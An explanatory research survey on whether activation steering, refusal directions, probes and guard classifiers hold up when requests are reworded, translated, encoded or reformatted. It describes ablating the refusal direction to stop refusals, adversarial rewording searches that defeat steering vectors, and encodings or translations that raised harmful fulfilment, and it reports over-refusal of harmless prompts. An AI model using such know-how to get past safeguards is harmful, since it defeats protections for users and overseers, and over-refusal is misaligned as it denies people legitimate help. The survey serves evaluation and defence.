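# Whether Inference-Time Safety Interventions Survive Paraphrase and Format Changes

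## What the interventions do and how an input's form can change

A large language model continues a prompt by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and appending one. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but some users get around this training, so developers add inference-time safety interventions, which act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Some interventions alter the model's internal state to steer its behaviour, for instance towards refusing. Others only monitor the model and flag requests or answers that look harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind runs such detectors in its Gemini models.

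Engineers build most of these interventions from example prompts, which may all share one style, such as short English commands. Users also write questions, fragments, misspelt notes and requests in Tamil, or paste in forty pages and ask about one line. A few keep rewording a request until it gets past the intervention. Whether an intervention built on one style still works on others is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of intervention because they compute different things.

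### Four operations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model's layers then update these lists in sequence, and each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, $h$. It is a vector, so it marks a point in a space that often has thousands of dimensions. Two prompts with the same meaning but different tokens will generally produce activations at different points.

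The simplest way to intervene is to add a fixed vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this notation, also used in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A common choice for $v$ is a difference in means, which is the model's average activation on one set of prompts minus its average on a contrasting set. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this difference from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using activations at the tokens that the chat format places after the user's text. When they added the resulting vector at one layer, chat models refused even harmless requests. The form of the prompts can already affect $v$ at this stage. If the harmful set held only commands and the harmless set only questions, the subtraction would capture the difference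 in grammar along with the difference in harm.

The second operation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction $r$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

The product $r \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $r$, and subtracting that multiple of $r$ from $h$ leaves no component along $r$. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction this way at every layer and token, and the models largely stopped refusing. This disables a safeguard, but a designer can use the same formula to suppress an unwanted trait.

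A probe changes nothing in the model. It reads the activation and compares a score with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{flag if } w \cdot h + b > \tau$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages $w \cdot h$ over all the tokens of a prompt before the comparison, so a long harmless passage can dilute a short harmful one. The response to a flag (a refusal, a warning, a human review) is a separate decision.

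The fourth operation ignores the activations of the deployed model and hands the text $x$ to a separate classifier:

$$\text{flag if } p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) \ge \tau$$

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a small classifier for prompts in Bangla, refuses when this probability reaches 0.43 and sends the prompt to review when its confidence in its label is too low. A guard model does the same job using a whole language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) notes that a second model can inspect an answer before the user receives it, but each call takes time and costs money, while a probe reuses computation that the deployed model has already done. A guard model also has its own tokens and activations, so a rewording that evades a probe may not evade the guard, and vice versa.

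Addition differs from the other two operations on activations. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) observes that addition applies a constant offset whatever the activation is, whereas removal is a function of the activation. As an invented example, suppose a request has $r \cdot h = 6$ in its usual wording and $r \cdot h = 2$ when reworded.

- Adding $3r$ moves them to 9 and 5. Both shift by 3.
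- Removing $r$ takes 6 from one and 2 from the other, and leaves both at 0.
- A probe that reads along $r$ with a threshold of 4 flags the first wording and misses the second.

Adding the same amount to both wordings, as in the first line, does not guarantee the same behaviour. If the model refuses only above 7, the addition produces a refusal for one wording and an answer for the other. More generally, a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). Removal can also fail after a rewording. In this toy case it brings both wordings to zero, but only along $r$. If the rewording produces the same behaviour through another direction, removing $r$ leaves that direction unchanged.

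### Kinds of form change

An input's surface form is everything about it except its meaning, including its wording, layout, length and language. The four inputs below ask the same question in different forms. The question is harmless but slightly sensitive, because a correct answer names combinations of substances that give off toxic gas.

1. Plain question: "Which household cleaners should I never mix?"
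2. Reworded command: "List the cleaning products that are dangerous in combination."
3. Multiple choice: "Which of these should I never mix with bleach? (A) cold water (B) an ammonia-based glass cleaner"
4. Wrapper: "I train new hotel staff and want a safety sheet for the supply cupboard. Which household cleaners should I never mix?"

A model should answer all four, and an intervention that blocks one and allows the other three is reacting to form. But the four may not really be the same question. The wrapper keeps the original request word for word and adds a purpose. The multiple-choice version narrows the subject to bleach and includes the answer among the options, so the model only has to pick it. Researchers can control for some of these differences. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares matched versions of each question in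 multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended form. Even when the content matches, some formats require the model to recognise an answer and others require it to produce one.

| Change | What it does to the text | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Drops, swaps or mistypes letters | Yes, while a reader can still recover the words |
| Synonyms | Replaces single words | Mostly; "dangerous" and "deadly" are not quite the same |
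| Full paraphrase | Rewrites the whole request in the same language | Only if the rewrite is faithful, which someone has to check |
| Sentence type | Turns a command into a question, or the reverse | Nearly always |
| Multiple choice | Offers candidate answers | The topic does; the task changes |
| Wrapper | Surrounds an unchanged request with a role-play, a story or a stated purpose | The request does; the prompt as a whole now contains more |
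| Added length | Puts other text or earlier conversation around the request | The request does, though context can change what it is for |
| Translation | Moves the request into another language | Yes, if the translation is good and the model knows the language |
| Encoding | Replaces the text with a cipher or code | Only for a reader able to decode it |

Results for the last two rows are the hardest to interpret. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote 440 unsafe requests, all phrased as commands, in 20 ways each and measured how often eight models of the time fulfilled them. Encoding the requests lowered fulfilment by 14 to 68 percentage points in seven of the models, mostly because they could not decode the requests and produced nonsense, which was scored as refusal. GPT-4o could decode some of them, and its fulfilment rose by 12 and 16 points on two of the four encodings.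 When the requests were translated into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, fulfilment rose by 55 to 60 points in Gemma 7B but fell by 28 to 58 points in Mistral 7B. Such a drop may reflect incomprehension rather than safety, and it could vanish as soon as the model improves.

Milder changes to the input had less effect in the same tests. Six of the eight models refused slightly more often when a request was phrased as a question instead of a command. Technical vocabulary raised fulfilment in all eight models by 8 to 19 points.

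The apparent size of a change to a prompt is a poor guide to how far it moves the activations. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the distance between the activations of prompts with the same meaning, in models of up to about four billion parameters. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the activations furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by what the paper calls paraphrases. These paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so "synonyms" would be a better name, and a full rewrite might well move the activations more. The proposed explanation is that a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

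Liu and Chu also found that the distance grows from layer to layer, from nearly zero to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B. Part of this growth may be an artefact, since activations in such models tend to get longer with depth. But the distance seems to affect the outputs, because they became less sensitive to wording when Liu and Chu made a pair of activations identical at a chosen layer.

Format also affects performance on ordinary tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that changing only spacing, separators and capital letters could shift accuracy by up to 76 points on some models. It also describes a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, though still affected. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between worked examples shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points. Current models are much better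 but still uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. That figure combines repetition with changes to the question, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from wording.

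### Ordinary variation and deliberate search

The same typo can come from a tired user or from a program that tried three hundred typos and kept the one that got past the intervention. We can draw very different conclusions about the intervention depending on which of these produced the typo.

Ordinary variation means that people choose their wording without regard to whether the intervention will catch it. The relevant measure is the intervention's average failure rate across the ways people phrase a request. In a deliberate search, someone tries a form, looks at the outcome and tries again, so the relevant measures are whether any form works and how many attempts it takes to find one. A low average failure rate offers little protection against such a search. If 2% of rewrites get through and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.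 Real attempts are not independent, and a clever searcher learns from failures, which can make the search much shorter.

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, ran a search of this kind against steering vectors. For each question $x$ they looked for a rewrite $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; P(y^+ \mid x', v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(x, x') \ge \epsilon$$

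where $y^+$ is the answer that the steering vector $v$ should promote. The similarity condition is there to keep the rewrite close in meaning, and the search stops once the probability falls below 0.3. The edits themselves are humble ones, typos and word substitutions. The paper motivates the work with users who mistype and rephrase, but its procedure selects the edits that do damage. Its failure rates therefore describe the worst near neighbours of a prompt that the search could find, and say little about how often an everyday typo would defeat the same vector. The converse mistake is probably more dangerous: to test on a few hundred random paraphrases and then describe the intervention as robust to attack.

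### Effect and protection

"The intervention survives rewording" can mean two things, and they can come apart. Suppose a team tests an intervention on harmful requests and then on rewrites of the same requests, with these (invented) refusal rates:

| | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Rewrites | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

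The intervention adds 35 points in both rows, so its effect survived the rewording. But rewording weakened the model's own refusals, so the intervention was adding to a lower baseline, and the model now answers 35% of the harmful requests, up from 5%. The constant effect is encouraging evidence that the steering vector captures something general, but the loss of protection is a concern for anyone about to deploy the model.

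The reverse can also happen. If the model refused 94% of the rewrites by itself and 95% with the intervention, protection would be as good as on the original prompts, but the intervention's effect would nearly disappear. Anyone who measured only the final refusal rate would wrongly attribute the model's own refusals to the intervention. A test should therefore also measure the refusal rate without the intervention, on both the rewrites and the originals.

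Whether the effect survived depends on the scale used to measure it. A refusal rate that starts at 60% can rise by at most 40 percentage points. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to answers, the intervention adds about 2.5 on the original prompts and about 1.5 on the rewrites, so the effect shrank on that scale.

An intervention can also score perfectly on harmful requests by making the model refuse everything. To catch this, researchers need harmless prompts that look harmful, which usually come from *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" and "Where can I buy a can of coke?", with 25 prompts in each of ten types. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with the smallest possible edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about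 killing a person. Llama 2 70B, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

XSTest is in a sense the reverse of a paraphrase test, since the vocabulary stays close while the meaning changes. *SafeRI* (2026) still uses it, pairing safe and unsafe openings of an answer to the same XSTest prompt to check that a detector responds to the answer and not just the question. But every XSTest prompt is a single-sentence question in English, so a low refusal rate doesn't show how a model would respond to the same content in a command, a multiple-choice item or a role-play.

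## Steering vectors when questions are reworded

A steering vector computed as a difference in means can capture style as well as harmfulness, so rewording a request without changing its meaning can change the vector's effect.

### How form enters a learned direction

Take an invented activation space with only two axes. The first records how harmful a request is, and the second records how much it reads like a blunt command. The harmful training prompts are all commands and average (2, 2), while the benign ones average (0, 0). The difference is (2, 2), which gives this direction of length one:

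$$v = \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A detector scores a request by projecting its activation onto $v$. The midpoint between the two averages is (1, 1), and its score of 1.41 is a natural threshold.

| Request | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the training style | (2, 2) | 2.83 | Flagged |
| Harmful, in another style | (2, −0.5) | 1.06 | Missed |
| Harmless, but a very blunt command | (0, 2.5) | 1.77 | Flagged |

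The missed request is exactly as harmful as the harmful training prompts, and the flagged one is completely harmless, so style causes both errors. Writing the benign training prompts as commands too would help, because they would then average (0, 2), and subtracting that from (2, 2) would leave (2, 0), which represents only harm. This works as long as a commanding style shifts harmful and harmless activations by the same amount. Collecting another thousand harmful commands would only make the estimate of (2, 2) more precise, leaving the errors in place.

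Steering with the mixed vector moves the activation equally along both axes, so half of the vector's squared length lies along the axis that makes the activation look more like a command's.

The same thing happens in real models. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the model's mistakes fall mostly in one class, contrasting its successes with its failures also contrasts the two labels, and the vector becomes roughly the average "follows" activation minus the average "contradicts" activation. Adding it may only push the model towards one answer. A vector extracted another way had the same problem, and accuracy on the "follows" examples fell to 44.2%.

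A developer might hope to spot a bad vector from the training activations alone. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several statistics for this, and the best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference in means, and the denominator sums the spread of activations within each set. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction.

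This is useful for finding vectors spoiled by noise, but it would not catch the problem in the toy example. The distracting features in the synthetic data were random and unrelated to set membership, whereas a style that every harmful prompt shares adds to $\mu$ without changing the scatter. In the toy example, the style doubles $\|\mu\|^2$ from 4 to 8, so the contaminated vector gets the better ratio. A high ratio shows that the vector separates the two training sets well, but is little evidence of whether it does so by harm or by style.

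### Why the same push has different effects

Even a clean vector can work on one wording and fail on another. Let $f(h)$ be an output score, such as the model's raw score (its logit) for a refusal minus its logit for an answer. For a small push,

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, \nabla f(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ lists how fast the score rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. The push $\alpha v$ is the same for every prompt, but the gradient depends on $h$, which changes with the wording.

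This problem arises because the layers above the steered one are not linear. If they were, the gradient would be constant. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives that ideal case, in which adding $m$ units of a concept's direction raises the log-odds of the concept by $a \cdot m$ for every input.

Suppose the mixed vector from the toy example pushes by (2, 2), and the gradient is (1, 0.5) for the original wording and (0.5, −0.75) for a rewording. The score rises by 2 + 1 = 3 for the original but changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the rewording, so a push towards refusal becomes a slight push towards answering. A push of (2, 0), with no style component, would have raised the score by 2 and 1 respectively. The two problems therefore compound each other, because the more style a vector contains, the more its effect depends on how the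 model responds to style at that prompt.

On this view, a steering vector is a compromise between the shifts that different inputs need. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives the vector from a small fine-tuned add-on to the model. It computes the shift the add-on would produce on each input, then chooses the constant vector that minimises the average squared distance to those shifts. That vector is their mean, and the remaining error is their variance. If the inputs need very different shifts, the constant vector will suit few of them.

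The formula above also ignores curvature, which matters more as the push gets larger. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured curvature in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for four behaviours including refusal. In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes to the steering vector produced large and erratic changes in output. These directions made up only 1% to 5% of the squared length of a difference-in-means vector, yet steering along them alone had the opposite of the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Subtracting 15 of them from the vector improved open-ended answers in all 25 conditions tested, even though it barely changed the vector (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).

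Azizi and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of the later layers, which vary most from input to input along the sharp directions. They did not test reworded prompts, but a reworded prompt is another input with its own gradient, so removing the sharp directions might also make a steering vector more robust to rewording.

### Unreliability before any rewording

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual prompts, whereas early papers mostly reported averages. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. For each question, they added the steering vector at several strengths and recorded the target answer's logit minus the other answer's. The slope of that difference against strength measures how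 steerable the question is.

For many questions the slope was negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to promote. In several datasets this happened for almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the target answer was labelled A or B, and Yes or No, so that the labels would cancel out of the vector. The vectors still worked better for some labels than others. The model was easier to steer when the target was B in a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A in one about self-awareness.

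Balancing the data was the right precaution, but it was not enough, and the first-order formula suggests why. Balancing removes the label from the vector $v$ but does not change the gradient, which may differ between prompts whose target is A and prompts whose target is B. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause.

They also extracted vectors under one system message or user instruction and applied them under another. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly easy to steer in the new one, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average. These changes altered the prompt's meaning, not just its wording. A typical one told the model that it believed no humans were watching it, which is an instruction to show the behaviour under test. The result is encouraging for rewording, since a change of meaning should disrupt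 steering more than a change of style, but it doesn't test rewording directly.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of training prompt, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The prompt types differed in whether they contained the answer, whether they began with an instruction and whether they included five worked examples. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, and no type was clearly best. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

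Oddly, the vectors themselves were often very different. For the same behaviour and questions, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is nearly a right angle. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because resampling within one prompt type gave vectors with a similarity above 0.99 when there were 200 or more examples.

Two nearly perpendicular steering vectors can perform equally well because only the component along the score's gradient affects the score. In an invented example, the vectors (1, 0.93) and (1, −0.93) have a cosine similarity of 0.07. If the gradient is (1, 0), each vector raises the score by 1. If rewording the question changes the gradient to (1, 0.5), the first vector raises the score by about 1.47 and the second by about 0.54.

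Braun and colleagues would not have seen such a split, because they used the same test format throughout, so their finding that prompt type matters little is established only for that format. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) attributes the failures to applying a linear intervention to behaviours that models often represent non-linearly.

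### Searching for rewordings that defeat a vector

Le and Le, whose search for damaging rewrites came up earlier, changed the test questions and kept the vector fixed. They extracted vectors in four ways:

- The mean difference is the same difference in means as before.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a probe to tell the two sets apart and uses the probe's weights as the vector.
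- ODESteer learns a score for how desirable an activation is and moves the activation uphill in small steps, so its push adapts to the input.

In theory, PCA looks the most sensitive to style. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that the direction of greatest variance need not be the intended one, and if prompts vary more in style than in content, PCA will return a direction that represents style.

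The questions came from six persona datasets, on traits such as conscientiousness and interest in self-improvement, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Le and Le used 800 from each for training and 100 for the final test. One of the three attacks swaps in synonyms, another mostly alters characters, and the third replaces words with suggestions from a language model. The five target models ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

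Two measures matter most. Let $LD(x)$ be the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer, and let the steering gain be

$$\Delta LD(x) = LD_{\text{steered}}(x) - LD_{\text{unsteered}}(x)$$

For each question $x$ with rewrite $x'$, the directional measure $R_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of questions for which the vector still pushes the right way on the rewrite. The strength measure $R_{\text{str}}$ is the share for which the gain has shrunk:

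$$R_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[\Delta LD(x') > 0] \qquad R_{\text{str}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[\Delta LD(x') < \Delta LD(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $S$ contains the questions on which the steered model gave the target answer a probability above 0.3 before the attack. A robust vector has a high $R_{\text{dir}}$ and a low $R_{\text{str}}$.

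The attacks lowered the target answer's probability to below 0.3 on 36% to 95% of test questions, depending on model, method and persona. In Qwen3-14B, the PCA vector for self-improvement shifted answers in the intended direction on 74% of questions before the attack and 10% after it. Le and Le quote this fall of 64 percentage points, but their appendix reports a slightly larger one, from 93% to 28%, for a mean-difference vector in the same model. No extraction method was consistently robust, and ODESteer's adaptive steering did not reliably protect against the attacks.

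The extreme results are misleading about the typical case, so the table below averages the appendix results for each model over the four methods and six personas.

| Model | Right direction, original | Right direction, rewritten | Gain shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 42% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57% | 48% | 57% |

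Qwen3-14B shows a severe failure and Llama a substantial one. In the other three models the vectors were already close to useless on the original questions, so there was little steering for a rewrite to destroy. (The paper's main table seems to mislabel its results for the largest model, since they match three other personas in the appendix. The averages above use the appendix.)

### What the search may have moved

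The probability that the attack lowers depends on the model's own inclination as well as on the vector:

$$LD_{\text{steered}}(x') = LD_{\text{unsteered}}(x') + \Delta LD(x')$$

A search can succeed by lowering either term. It can find a wording that makes the underlying model answer No without changing the vector's effect.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attack clearly changed the base model's answers. On the conscientiousness questions, the average probability of the target answer was 0.94 both without steering and with the PCA vector, and it fell to 0.14 after the attack. The vector was adding nothing before the attack, so losing its effect cannot explain a drop of 0.80. The main table gives the unsteered model's probability only for the original questions, not for the rewrites, so readers could easily attribute the whole drop to steering failing.

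The final probabilities are also less informative than they look. Le and Le observe that they end up near or below 0.25 in every setting, but the search stops once the probability falls below 0.3, so many were bound to end just under that threshold.

The strength setting may be one reason the steering was weak. The PCA and ITI vectors have length one, and Le and Le added them at strength 1 in every model. Tan and colleagues had avoided such vectors because their length is unrelated to the natural scale of a model's activations and would need tuning. But the strength setting can't be the only reason, because the mean-difference vector keeps its natural length and also did almost nothing in the largest model.

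The directional and strength measures are sounder because they subtract the unsteered model's answer on the same rewrite. But the strength measure counts any loss, however small. If a rewrite changed the gain only at random, the gain would shrink about half the time, so the no-effect value of $R_{\text{str}}$ is roughly 0.5, not zero. Qwen3-4B averages 0.47, and in 13 of its 24 combinations of method and persona, the gain shrank on fewer than half of the questions. Le and Le's statement that steering weakens on nearly every input fits Llama and Qwen3-14B but not the other models. Rewriting each question at random, with the same number of edits, would have given a proper baseline for both measures.

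Many of the directional scores are about 0.5 even on the original questions, which Le and Le interpret as chance. But in 24 of the 120 combinations, the score is 0.50 to two decimal places both before and after the attack, and random answers would vary more. A more likely explanation is that these vectors push the model towards the same word, such as Yes, on every question. If Yes is the target answer for half of the questions, the vector helps on exactly that half, however they are worded. On this reading, the vector encodes an answer token instead of a persona, which would make it another case of the contamination in the two-axis example. Its stable score would then not be evidence that a persona vector survives rewording.

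Automatic word substitution may also change a question's meaning, in which case a different answer is not a failure.

These objections leave a finding that is narrower than the one in the abstract but still important. Especially in Qwen3-14B, small edits chosen to undermine the steering reversed the effect of vectors that had worked on most of the original questions, on a measure that controls for the base model. Someone relying on such a vector as a safeguard should assume that a determined user can find wordings that defeat it.

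### Shifts in the best layer

A developer must also choose the layer at which to add the vector. Le and Le used LayerNavigator, an automatic method that scores each layer by how well the two sets of training activations separate at that layer and how consistently the individual pairs align with the overall direction. They then rewrote the training questions with the same attacks and ran the method again.

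The chosen layer often moved a long way. The abstract gives a maximum shift of 17 layers, but the main results include shifts of 20 for PCA vectors in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the appendix lists one of 21 for an ITI vector in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These figures are averages over three attacks, so the shift under a single attack may have been larger.

A large shift in the chosen layer does not necessarily make steering worse. If twenty layers have almost the same score, a tiny disturbance can change which one ranks first while steering works about equally well at all of them. Le and Le found signs of this with ITI, whose score profile kept its shape better than any other method's even where the top layer jumped. Comparing the chosen layer with the one that steers best is more informative. After the rewriting, LayerNavigator's choice was further from the best layer in 29 of the 36 combinations in the main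 results, but it was sometimes far off even on the original questions. For one PCA vector in the largest model, it missed by 35 layers on the original questions and by 10 on the rewritten ones.

### Milder rewordings

Tests with ordinary paraphrases give better results. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) extracted vectors with one instruction template. For each test, it picked a variant at random, either a rewrite by GPT-4.5 or a set of five worked examples. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the best steering strength changed somewhat, but the overall benefit remained. The variants changed the instruction around each problem, which is an easier test than rewording the problem itself.

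*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studied vectors that change which software tool a model calls. Rebuilding the vectors from paraphrased requests left steering almost unchanged in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Vectors built from ambiguous or indirect requests, such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?" for a weather tool, had a weaker effect. The jacket question never mentions weather, so its vector may have been weaker because the activations represented the concept less strongly.

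The most detailed evidence comes from programming. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) edited the key–value cache, a store of intermediate results that a model reuses as it generates text. They computed the difference between the caches for two tasks, such as summing the digits of a number and multiplying them, and added it to the cache of another prompt. They counted an edit as successful only if the resulting program ran and passed its tests.

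In the main experiments, the prompts used to create the edit described each task in the same words as the prompt that received it, so the edits might have done little more than transfer that specific text. Christensen and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions. In some conditions, none of the prompts used to create the edit shared the recipient's phrasing. Most edits still worked, though the success rate was noticeably lower.

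A harder test applied each edit, such as "double the result", to a base task, programming language and wording, none of which had been used to make it. The edits succeeded in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV7-13.3B, 88 in Qwen3.6-27B, 71 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 48 in Gemma-4-31B. None of the random or deliberately wrong edits produced the target program. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program contained a recognizable but incorrect attempt at the right modification.

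These results do not refute Le and Le. Christensen and colleagues used a fixed set of paraphrases and did not search for the worst one, so the two papers measure different things, and both could be right about the same vector. The programming experiments also had conditions that a safety intervention would lack. The two Gemma models and Qwen3.6-27B ranked highest of 26 models screened for keeping a usable summary of the task in the part of the cache being edited. Christensen and colleagues added RWKV7-13.3B because it carries all its information forward in a recurrent state, which they could edit directly. In most of the tests, the models could not look back at the original description while writing, whereas a chat model being steered towards refusal can always see the user's request. The same kind of edit largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, which was not one of these four, and it was too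 weak to override the description when that model could still see it.

### Averaging over phrasings

If a style shared by the training prompts contaminates a vector, an obvious remedy is to write the prompts in several styles. Suppose the harmful prompts in the two-axis example come in four styles, with style coordinates 2, −1, 0.5 and −1.5. The coordinates average zero, so the direction becomes (1, 0) with a threshold of 1. The harmful request that the old detector missed now scores 2, and the harmless command scores 0.

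Real styles will not cancel exactly. If they vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the style left in an average over $k$ of them has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so four phrasings halve the contamination and sixteen cut it to a quarter. The phrasing itself has to vary, because Braun and colleagues found that more examples of one kind converge on that kind's own vector. The harmful and harmless prompts also need the same mix of styles. If sixteen styles of harmful command were set against sixteen styles of harmless question, the vector would still separate commands from questions.

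The evidence for this remedy is moderately good. When Christensen and colleagues averaged each edit over several phrasings, the loss on paraphrased prompts shrank. In the harder test, pooling several sources worked better than using one in all four models. They suggest that averaging suppresses what is peculiar to each phrasing. Rewriting the data without adding variety may not help. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) rebuilt its vectors from a paraphrased corpus, and they still worked but more weakly.

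Le and Le tried a related approach, extracting vectors from the attacked training questions. This recovered part of the lost steering for the mean-difference and PCA vectors in the medium and large models, mostly without hurting performance on the original questions. ITI gained less and ODESteer almost nothing. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer using it would miss some of the gain. The test also seems generous to the new vectors, because it used the same three kinds of edit that had produced their training data, and the search had apparently found the test rewrites by attacking the old vectors. A fresh search against the new vectors might well find other rewrites that weaken them.

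Averaging can improve the steering vector but doesn't change the gradient at each prompt, so the effect of even a perfectly clean vector will still vary with wording. Adding more phrasings to the training set gives the best single compromise between them, but when two phrasings need different changes to the model's activations, no fixed vector can provide both.

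## Refusal directions when a request changes format

Most of the vectors discussed so far promote a personality trait or a way of answering. A developer building a safeguard is more likely to use the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The developer can add this direction to make a model refuse more, or measure an activation's component along it to estimate roughly whether the model is about to refuse. Both uses depend on the direction working the same way when a request changes format.

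### The single direction of 2024

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate refusal direction for every layer and every token position after the user's text. They tested each one on a small validation set and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and produced it when added, provided it changed little else. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

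Removing the direction largely stopped refusals, so refusal depended on it. Adding it was enough to make models refuse even harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

Even in these experiments, the text around a request sometimes affected the results greatly. Arditi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction by editing the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it during inference, and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of them with its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it.

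### Several directions, and harmfulness apart from refusal

Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

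Removing one direction therefore leaves much of another in place. If two unit vectors have cosine similarity $c$, removing the first from the second leaves $1 - c^2$ of its squared length, which is 75% when $c = 0.5$. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals into answers on a shared test set, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 81% of them into answers. The mixed direction also turned the most refusals into answers in the other two models, although one individual direction came fairly close in Qwen 7B, with 74% against 87% for the mixed direction.

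The directions differed much less in their effects when they were added. At the strengths Joad and colleagues selected, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Only the style of refusal varied, from terse confusion to moral judgement. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob for whether the model refuses.

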